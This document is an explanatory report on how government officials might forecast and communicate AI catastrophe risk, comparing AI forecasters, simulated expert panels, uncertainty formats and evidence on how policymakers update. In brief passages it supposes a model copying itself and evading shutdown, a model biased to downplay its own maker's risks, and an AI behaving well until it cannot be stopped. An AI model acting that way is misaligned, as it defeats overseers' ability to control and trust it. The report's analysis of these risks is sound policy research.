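Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids an old baseline by comparing AI systems each season with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose answers it hides. The professionals beat the top ten systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in early 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that they led by only 0.26 points that summer, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and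 fifth place in the site's open competition in September. Good Judgment's complaint about the 2024 baseline is fair, but these newer contests support the same conclusion as ForecastBench.

Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that ForecastBench uses only yes/no questions and doesn't test whether AI can write a good question. In the company's trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer, so an official should not let a chatbot define the catastrophe whose probability she is estimating.

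She also needs conditional forecasts, one for release and one for delay. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts around late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was improving but still behind the top superforecasters.

Her forecast for a delay, like the forecasts for a pause in AI development, may reflect more than the effect of the delay itself, since officials may delay only the models that alarm their testers. One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each combination of test result and decision, then compare release with delay for the same result. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works. The Institute is testing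 AI systems' grasp of cause and effect with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

Forecasters have also done poorly at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, within the year, but AI did solve one.

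### An assistant for one person

The simplest way to use AI is as an assistant. The official asks a chatbot for similar past cases, arguments or a numerical estimate, then makes her own forecast. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this approach from November 2023. The 991 participants, recruited from an online research platform, forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea the following month.

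One group of forecasters used GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used a weaker chatbot instructed not to forecast. Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the superforecaster assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one. Excluding one unusual question about Bitcoin, the reductions were 41% and 29%, respectively.

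The biased assistant helped even though its refugee forecast, when the researchers asked for it directly, was 471% too high, compared with 20% too high for the good assistant. Many participants probably didn't know the right order of magnitude, so even a poor number kept them from guessing wildly. That benefit may not carry over to forecasts of a catastrophe, because nobody knows the right order of magnitude and the assistant's number could also be a wild guess.

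Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that AI assistance helped weaker forecasters more than stronger ones. They also found no consistent loss of accuracy when they combined the forecasts of people who had used the same assistant. But if five officials consult one chatbot about an event with no known base rate, they could all repeat its error.

How people use an assistant may matter as much as its quality. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot in which 77 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, forecast live prediction-market questions. Ming sorted those with AI access into three groups by how they had worked.

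| Forecaster | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly copied the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | none | 0.055 |

The 42 people with AI scored about 0.136 on average, barely better than those without it and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess they had already made did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, apparently because they used it to reinforce what they already thought. The nine who beat the AI were more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong. These groups are very small, and people chose how to work with the AI, so the differences may come from the people rather than the method.

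Asking an official for her own estimate before showing her the AI's protects her from anchoring on the AI's number, but she may then use the AI to confirm her own. It might be better to record her estimate, have the AI give the best evidence against it, and show her the AI's estimate only after she has revised hers. Nobody has tested this order on officials or on rare events.

### A panel of simulated experts

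An organiser can also replace the human panel altogether. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, language models played the experts in eight of the nine cyberattack models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested how far such a panel can be trusted. Their version of the Delphi method has four steps:

1. An analyst defines the quantity and writes a briefing.
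2. Five copies of a language model, each with a different persona, such as a malware engineer or an intelligence analyst, give private estimates with reasons.
3. Another copy summarises the estimates and arguments without names.
4. The five revise their estimates, and the organiser takes the mean or median.

Lorenz and Fritz first had panels predict something measurable: how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time and gave the panel the rest. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and the tests. The panels evidently relied on prior information about particular AI systems, and they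 would have much less of it for an unreleased model.

Lorenz and Fritz measured agreement with human experts separately from those high correlations, though the two are sometimes easy to confuse. In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity specialists had estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in making malware with AI help. The human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8.

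The simulated panels agreed less with human experts on less familiar subjects. On the ransomware questions from Barrett and colleagues' study, they came close to the human specialists on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm, while the human experts gave 120 mm. An AI catastrophe is a much less familiar subject than ransomware or sea-level rise.

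Small ambiguities in the briefing also changed the answers. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a ransomware victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. When asked about the payment, four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. They could find the mistake because the models had recorded their reasoning and they had a human answer for comparison. A catastrophe panel would leave the same record even without a human answer, so someone should read it and rerun the question in several wordings.

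Giving one model several personas adds little independent judgement. In the first round, answers from different personas on the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart, while answers from the same persona on different models were 4.8 points apart. After the summary and revision, those gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. If the errors of five personas had a correlation of 0.95, their estimates would contain about as much information as one independent estimate, but an official could easily mistake their close agreement for strong evidence.

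Using models from several developers helps, but they are trained on much of the same text and may share its mistakes. Combining many systems also doesn't make up for poor forecasts. In the summer contest, the combined forecast of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, although the top ten nearly matched them.

### A forecaster that keeps running

A standing automated forecaster returns to the same question as news arrives. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model searches a news archive on each scheduled date, reads the articles, runs calculations such as base rates, and reports a probability for each outcome. It can keep notes for the next date. Once the outcome is known, the developers grade each forecast with a scoring rule and use the grades to train the model. On one set of test questions, training raised the accuracy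 of the model's top choice from 41.6% to 50.5%. The model got better at both finding evidence and turning it into probabilities.

Governments have begun to buy such forecasts. Mantic, which sells them, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A department deciding on AI releases could have an AI system make weekly forecasts about warning signs that will resolve soon, such as whether an evaluator will find that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown. The department could use the system's record on those questions to decide whether to keep relying on it. It could not learn from the system's answer to the catastrophe question in the same way, because that answer would never be scored.

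The prompt can also determine much of the answer. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own AI systems includes the reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for most questions, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk started their argument from the same assumption. An official who gets a low estimate from this prompt may therefore be seeing the effect of that assumption. The prompt also asks for a percentage between 0 and 100, which could turn an estimate of 1 in 2,000 into 1%. Telling the system to assume fast progress doesn't fix the bias towards the status quo, because, according to the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems then raise all their estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

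### When a developer's model judges AI

OpenAI and Anthropic make the two models that Lorenz and Fritz relied on most, and both companies need governments' permission or goodwill to release new models. On the malware questions, Anthropic's Claude gave higher risk estimates than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so the choice of supplier can change the estimate. The difference doesn't show that either company influenced the answers, and the questions were about the misuse of AI in general, not the models' own successors.

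A developer could unintentionally lower its model's estimates of catastrophe risk, for instance by training the model to sound reassuring about its own safety. Bias in election forecasts would soon show up in a model's accuracy scores, but a similar bias about catastrophe could go unnoticed for decades. Developers would be more tempted to introduce such a bias if a law tied restrictions to an automated forecast.

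Officials should leave a developer's own AI models off any panel that judges its release, because those models may be biased in its favour, though its rivals' models come from companies that might gain from a delay. Officials could also test for favouritism by giving each model the same briefing several times, changing only the developer's name. If a model's risk estimate is lower when the briefing names its own maker, they should discard its estimate. The test wouldn't catch a tendency to underestimate the danger of AI in general, since the estimate would be too low whichever developer was named.

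## Reporting ignorance alongside a probability

An official who hears that the risk is 1% can't tell from the number alone whether it comes from a thousand past cases or from a hunch. Some critics say she should ignore such numbers about AI catastrophe. Others would keep the number and also ask how much the forecaster doesn't know.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past cases, derive the number from a model, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

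Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases, and using a different set of drivers might change their estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of AI causing human extinction, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that this is a matter of degree, and the objection is weaker for less severe harms. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid that kills 1,000 people resembles past blackouts and cyberattacks, even if experts disagree about which to use for the estimate.

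A good model can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts because the system is purely physical. AI risk has no such model. Jackson and colleagues agree that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the key numbers in them, and that most analyses convey this through narrative, which makes it hard to set a risk threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, though this is also true of dam models, which regulators still use. A more serious problem is that nobody has tested the total probability from an AI risk model against outcomes.

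That leaves trust in the forecaster's judgement, which would normally come from her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone overstates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

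These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores more than the difference in skill does. When two forecasters answer the same questions, as in the earlier comparison of 0.1% with 1%, a few hundred questions about rare events can be enough to tell them apart. A long record could therefore show that someone overestimates small risks, but skill at forecasting floods may not carry over to AI.

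*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) points to a partial remedy, a new project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of several sizes, from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of humanity. The forecasts of smaller losses can be checked against outcomes, and Harford thinks we might learn something from those losses about the larger ones. We would if a catastrophe is a bigger version of an ordinary accident, but an AI that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no small losses first.

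Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score inflates estimates, because it heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that then happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best report is the mean, 0.505%, which is about 50 times the lower figure. That is the probability her own beliefs imply, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

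Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, writing that the estimates were no more rigorous than two years earlier. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz takes a similar view of p(doom). The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than those who give higher figures, a judgment she couldn't make if she had no idea at all of the risk.

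### Outcomes nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what liver damage is and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong, and they tend to imagine only disasters like those of the past.

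Paths to disaster that nobody has thought of are a serious problem for staged models, which usually leave them out. They are less of a problem for a yes-or-no question about whether an event will kill at least 1,000 people, because an unforeseen disaster that kills that many counts as a "yes". The official can state a probability without listing every path, though she has little basis for deciding how much to add for the missing ones.

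Carpenter and colleagues also want to keep using numbers. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating the exercise would gradually shrink the set of disasters nobody has imagined. Their precedent is the US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The programme told insurers to assume the bomb had gone off, so it is a precedent for estimating the damage but not the probability, which an official also needs.

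### Replies to the critics

An official who refuses to estimate the risk must still decide whether to release the model, and either choice implies a judgment about whether the risk is high enough to justify holding it back. A reader's comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay makes a similar point by asking how the essay can say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thinks the policies should also help if the risk is high.

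The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good reason for a minister who blocks a company's product to give the company more justification than "the panel said 1%". But a principle about who has to justify what is not evidence that the risk is low. People exposed to a dangerous model could also reasonably reject the belief that it was safe.

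An official who replaces the number with words is still guessing. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander notes that "unlikely" could describe either a 5% or a 25% chance of people landing on Mars by 2050, although a space agency might plan differently for each. Narayanan and Kapoor also use numbers when they remark that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. That puts their own limit for optimism near 0.015%, which is more informative than "negligible".

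A rough number also gives colleagues something to challenge. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes how President Obama asked advisers for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the agency's mistakes over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. If both men had said "probably", Obama might not have known they disagreed. The paper also cites Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, earlier scholars of government decisions, who knew of "no better way" to expose hidden differences.

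Alexander argues that a probability doesn't need a companion figure for ignorance. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, he reasons, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. This is right for a single bet, but an official can often wait and decide again, and how far new evidence should move her estimate depends on the evidence already behind it. One more failure raises a 1% estimate to about 1.1% if the estimate came from 10 failures in 1,000 releases, but to about 2% if it came from 1 failure in 100.

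### Belief, plausibility and the triplet

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way for experts to state how much they don't know. It uses a six-sided die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden.

Of the six faces, one is known to have a star, two are known to be blank, and three are hidden. The known star gives 1/6 support for a star, which Lohn calls the Belief. As many as four faces could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden faces. If you assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, the probability of a star is 1/3.

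For AI risk, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is her certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is her ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I, or 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% chance could hold very different views:

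| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert thinks she has all the relevant evidence, and three-quarters of it points to safety. The second has almost no evidence either way. An official might ask the first which safeguards she is relying on, and the second what research would help.

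Lohn also shows that two people can see the same case for catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] puts the probability at 0.1%, and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] puts it at 25%. Their Beliefs are identical, so they should argue about the evidence for safety. Nobody has asked the two sides of the adversarial collaboration for triplets, but Lohn suspects their Beliefs differ.

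To get a triplet, an official would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If she were on the panel, she would answer the same questions. Lohn reports no test of whether officials understand the answers or make better decisions with them.

### Where the triplet misleads

The probability formula leaves out I, which for the second expert is 99.6% of the triplet. This works for the die if the hidden faces are like the visible ones, but an official has no reason to assume that the unknown evidence about AI is like the known evidence. Lohn notes in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a starting probability of 50%. Splitting the second expert's ignorance evenly would give 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%, instead of 25%. If she starts from a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability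 is 0.001 + 0.996 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%.

The same triplet can therefore give a probability of 0.11%, 25% or 50%, depending on how the official treats the ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly repeats ordinary extremizing's mistake of treating 50% as the starting point for a rare event.

The formula also fails when there is no evidence against a catastrophe. An expert who reports [0.01, 0, 0.99] has only slight evidence for a catastrophe, yet C / (C + N) gives 100%. For [0, 0, 1], the formula is undefined.

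Plausibility can also mislead officials by alarming them. The second expert's 99.7% means only that she has little evidence against a catastrophe, but it would look terrifying in a headline. Lohn accepts that high ignorance may produce alarmingly large numbers and lead to more aggressive policy.

The size of I is itself a guess. To put her ignorance at 99.6%, an expert would have to know how much she hasn't thought of. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review that drew on about 370 publications, separates ignorance from ordinary gaps in knowledge. It uses the word for cases where people don't know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms, so they can't give even a plausible range.

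### Combining conflicting triplets

Lohn illustrates the combination rules with two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Suppose each counts the rest as evidence of safety, which gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying their certainties shows where they agree and conflict:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

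Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the other two figures by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Plausibility is 32% under Yager's rule and 4.2% under Dempster's.

If the experts meant the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. These don't conflict, so both rules give [0.32, 0, 0.68]. The combined Belief in catastrophe is about ten times the earlier Yager figure, although the experts' certainties of catastrophe are still 15% and 20%. An organiser who has only those two percentages can't combine them properly without asking what the experts meant by the rest.

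Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If ten officials each report [0.15, 0, 0.85], Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, even if all ten relied on the same paragraph of a briefing.

Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for people who share evidence. With two experts, this multiplies the matching entries, takes square roots and rescales the results to add up to 1. The ten officials' combined triplet would stay at [0.15, 0, 0.85]. But the method can fail when experts report zeros. If one expert reports [0.15, 0, 0.85] and another reports [0.20, 0.80, 0], the products for safety and ignorance are both zero. The pooled result is then [1, 0, 0], which means complete certainty of catastrophe, even though neither expert was more than 20% certain of it.

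Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that no single rule is always best. Until there is better evidence, an organiser should show officials the separate triplets rather than combine them.

### Probability ranges

A range is easier to explain. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who reports a 25% to 50% chance that a model will produce inaccurate information, instead of a single figure of 40%. An official on a panel would give the lowest and highest probabilities she considers reasonable and, as in the IDEA protocol, a best guess. If her range for a catastrophe is 0.01% to 1%, her uncertainty affects the decision when the department's limit is 0.1% but not when it is 2%. The range doesn't show whether her uncertainty comes from limited evidence or from a dispute between two well-informed camps.

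The closest test on decision makers used temperature ranges. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues showed climate models' forecasts of warming by 2100 to 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them active negotiators. Some saw only the average and a band covering 90% of the forecasts, while others also saw a dot for every model. Those who saw the dots generally gave estimates closer to the forecasts. The format made no significant difference among 140 business students, so testing only students would have missed the effect.

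This somewhat supports showing officials every panel member's estimate along with the range. But the policymakers were judging a measurable temperature using established models. Nobody knows whether a range of probabilities for an AI catastrophe would help officials as much.

### Confidence ratings

US intelligence agencies attach a level of confidence, such as "low", to many of their judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain that one label covers too many things, from the number of sources to the risk of deception. They would replace it with three ratings:

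- How reliable is the evidence, as opposed to the assumptions the analyst started with?
- How widely do reasonable people disagree about the probability?
- How much could the estimate change with further study in the time available?

In 2007, the CIA was virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but it couldn't find the programme's other parts and reported low confidence. President Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so there was time to learn more. In the bin Laden case, Obama first asked for more intelligence, and he acted once the agencies had run out of feasible ways to get it, even though the evidence was weaker than in Syria.

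Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the ratings in 2016 on 223 national security professionals at the US National War College, the group in this research most like the officials who might decide on AI. Each professional read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, analysts gave a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a compound. The researchers randomly varied whether the descriptions included little or much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their view. Each of the three ratings separately influenced how the professionals judged the decisions.

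The experiment shows that officials notice the ratings and can use them, but it doesn't show that the ratings improve their decisions. Its probabilities were also far higher than most catastrophe estimates. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could tell the three ratings apart when making political forecasts, so the ratings don't seem to require specialist training.

| Method | What the official is asked | What she learns | Test on decision makers |
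|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | How strong is the evidence for a catastrophe, and how strong is the evidence against it? | Whether a probability reflects evidence of safety or a lack of evidence | None reported |
| Range | What are the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities? | Whether the uncertainty could change the decision | 217 climate policymakers, with temperature forecasts |
| Probability with three ratings | How good is the evidence, how wide is the disagreement, and what could further study change? | Whether to trust the number and whether waiting would help | 223 national security professionals, with invented scenarios |

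The three ratings have the best support, and the last is the most relevant to a decision about delay. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing Friedman and Zeckhauser, judge that AI extinction forecasts do badly on the first two. On the third, these forecasts may be fairly firm, because participants in the forecasting tournament barely changed their estimates after months of argument. An estimate for one new model can be much less firm. Suppose its safety tests finish in six weeks and the panel expects the results to move its estimate from 1% to either 0.2% or 5%. The minister should know that before she decides whether to wait.

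## How officials respond to forecasts they are given

A minister who receives the panel's 1% estimate already has an opinion about the model, and perhaps a policy to defend. Researchers have measured how much officials change their minds when they see new evidence, but not yet when that evidence is a forecast of AI catastrophe.

### How far officials move

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers and staff of development agencies.

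Participants divided 100% probability among the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment, saw the results of two imaginary studies, and then divided it again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether one of the results was two percentage points better or worse than the participant expected. They also varied whether the results came with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none.

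Under Bayes' rule, and with bell-shaped uncertainty, a person should move a fraction k of the way from her old estimate to the new evidence:

k = V(old) / (V(old) + V(new))

V is the variance, the square of the typical error. Suppose an official puts the risk from a model at 0.1% and thinks her log-odds are typically off by 1. A panel then gives her an estimate of 1%. If the panel's log-odds are also typically off by 1, k is 1/2 and she should move to 0.32%. If they are typically off by 3, k is 1/10 and she should move only to 0.13%. An official who ignores the panel's uncertainty would arrive at the same figure in both cases.

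Participants in the experiment paid too little attention to the margins of error, and they changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad. The odds of an estimate moving more than halfway to the new evidence were about twice as high when that evidence was better than expected. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical participant would estimate a programme's effect to be 9% larger than Bayes' rule implies, with a 95% range that is 31% too narrow. Policymakers weren't significantly more biased than researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes.

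The answers were noisy, however. Only 55% fell between the old estimate and the new evidence, and many people overshot the evidence or moved away from it. Both biases were also not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

Participants did respond to uncertainty when they had real money to allocate. In another part of the experiment, 308 of them divided a small sum among cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Wide margins of error lowered the share for cash payments by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7. A minister who reacted the same way to an uncertain risk estimate would ask for more tests.

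It is less clear what the preference for good news implies for AI, because a low risk estimate is welcome to a minister who wants the release and awkward for one who has campaigned for a ban. *Belief updating* reports a laboratory experiment that found no such preference in purely financial decisions. The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* describes the reverse pattern among people who strongly believe in man-made climate change, who changed their beliefs more when they learned that warming might be worse than they thought. Perhaps people give more weight to news that fits what they already believe. If officials do the same, a single forecast could increase the disagreement between two ministers.

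### Words and numbers in a briefing

Intelligence agencies often avoid giving officials numerical probabilities. In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies wrote that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in a 2015 memo the Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether numbers make officials too ready to act.

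Researchers recruited 407 national security officials at two military colleges, 62% of them serving US officers. All of them read about a proposed raid to free hostages, and 208 also read about a drone strike and aid to a local security force. The researchers randomly assigned officials to see the same probabilities either in words or as percentages. The officials then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

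Among the 199 who read only about the raid, percentages lowered average support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. In the group of 208, support for acting on the same version of the raid fell by a similar 0.92 points, but support across all three scenarios fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Percentages clearly didn't make officials rush into action, but it is less certain that they make officials more cautious in general.

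The version in words may also have made the raid sound safer than the version in percentages. The researchers matched each phrase to the middle of its range on a seven-step scale, which makes "unlikely" about 35%. But an earlier review of how people read such words, which Friedman and colleagues cite, puts "unlikely" at 16%. Officials who read that the raid was unlikely to harm civilians may therefore have imagined about half the risk that their colleagues saw as a percentage. They may also have imagined a higher chance of success. The percentages were 65% that the hostages were there and 80% that soldiers could then rescue them, or 52% overall, while the review's figures for "likely" and "very likely" give 59%. Officials did see the order of the seven phrases, which may have reduced these differences.

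The result is hard to apply to an AI release because the risky choice in these scenarios was also the proposed action. Numbers may make officials wary of risk, which would make a minister more inclined to delay the release, or wary of whatever someone proposes, which would make her less inclined to approve a ban.

Officials made less accurate estimates when they answered in percentages than when they chose from seven phrases for likelihood. In a study where 208 officials judged 35 statements about foreign affairs, those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse because they gave more extreme answers. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap, and the difference was not significant among the better half. Training may help, since a two-minute briefing in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reduced the same kind of overconfidence.

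For catastrophes, the phrases are too coarse to replace percentages. On the seven-step scale, "remote" covers everything from 0% to 14%, so 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10 get the same word. Officials also disagree about what the words mean. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen interviewed 25 people with experience of US national security policy and analysis for *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022). Most took "moderately likely" to mean between 50% and 75%, with an average of 56%, and most said they would rather have a percentage.

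Agencies that insist on expressing probabilities in words could choose clearer ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales of probability words from evidence of how people understand them. Readers understood these better than the official scales of the UN's climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence. A briefing on catastrophe risk would still need to give a number beside each word.

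Decision makers may also simplify the numbers they hear. Estimates that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound ran from 40% to 95%. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) quotes President Obama as calling it "a 55-45 situation" a week after the raid, and notes that in other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. This simplification did limited damage because the estimates were spread around the middle of the scale. But if a panel's estimates ran from 0.1% to 20% with a median of 1%, a minister who treated them as a coin flip would replace that 1% with 50%.

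### Forecasting platforms inside government

Governments have tried to supply officials with forecasts for more than twenty years, and few of the projects have lasted.

| Platform | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market (US) | 2003 | Closed within the year after objections to betting on national security |
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market (US) | 2010 to 2020 | 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts; funding then ran out |
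| Aggregative Contingent Estimation (US) | 2010 to 2015 | Sponsored the tournaments that identified the superforecasters; agencies circulated the training but made little use of the forecasts |
| Cosmic Bazaar (UK) | From 2020 | 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries took part in the first year |

The American prediction market ran on a classified network, and participants traded points instead of money. Researchers found its forecasts more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. But one person who knew the market well estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it, or at most one report for every 9,500 forecasts. The National Intelligence Council took over the market, then handed it back to the research agency that had started it. That agency decided running a permanent service was not its job.

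Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could survive beyond the research stage. They then sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied, and one answer could count towards several:

- 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of a responsible office or of any career reward for analysts who used the forecasts.
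- 56% pointed to decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities.
- 48% thought that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were.
- 8% pointed to difficulty of use, and 8% to distrust of methods they couldn't follow.

Samotin and colleagues stress that these are perceptions and may not be the real causes. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. Another said he had ignored the forecasts in his own work as an analyst because he took the forecasters for bored colleagues without "an actual job". Many interviewees thought a single senior champion could solve much of the problem, because analysts would supply forecasts if an under-secretary asked for them.

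Ciocca and colleagues reach similar conclusions, but this is probably not independent support, because Horowitz co-wrote both papers, each draws on 25 interviews, and some of the remarks match. Ciocca and colleagues suggest Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's internal forecasting market, as a possible model because so many people took part. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to estimate, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. Participation doesn't show that any minister used the forecasts, and the government has since closed the market.

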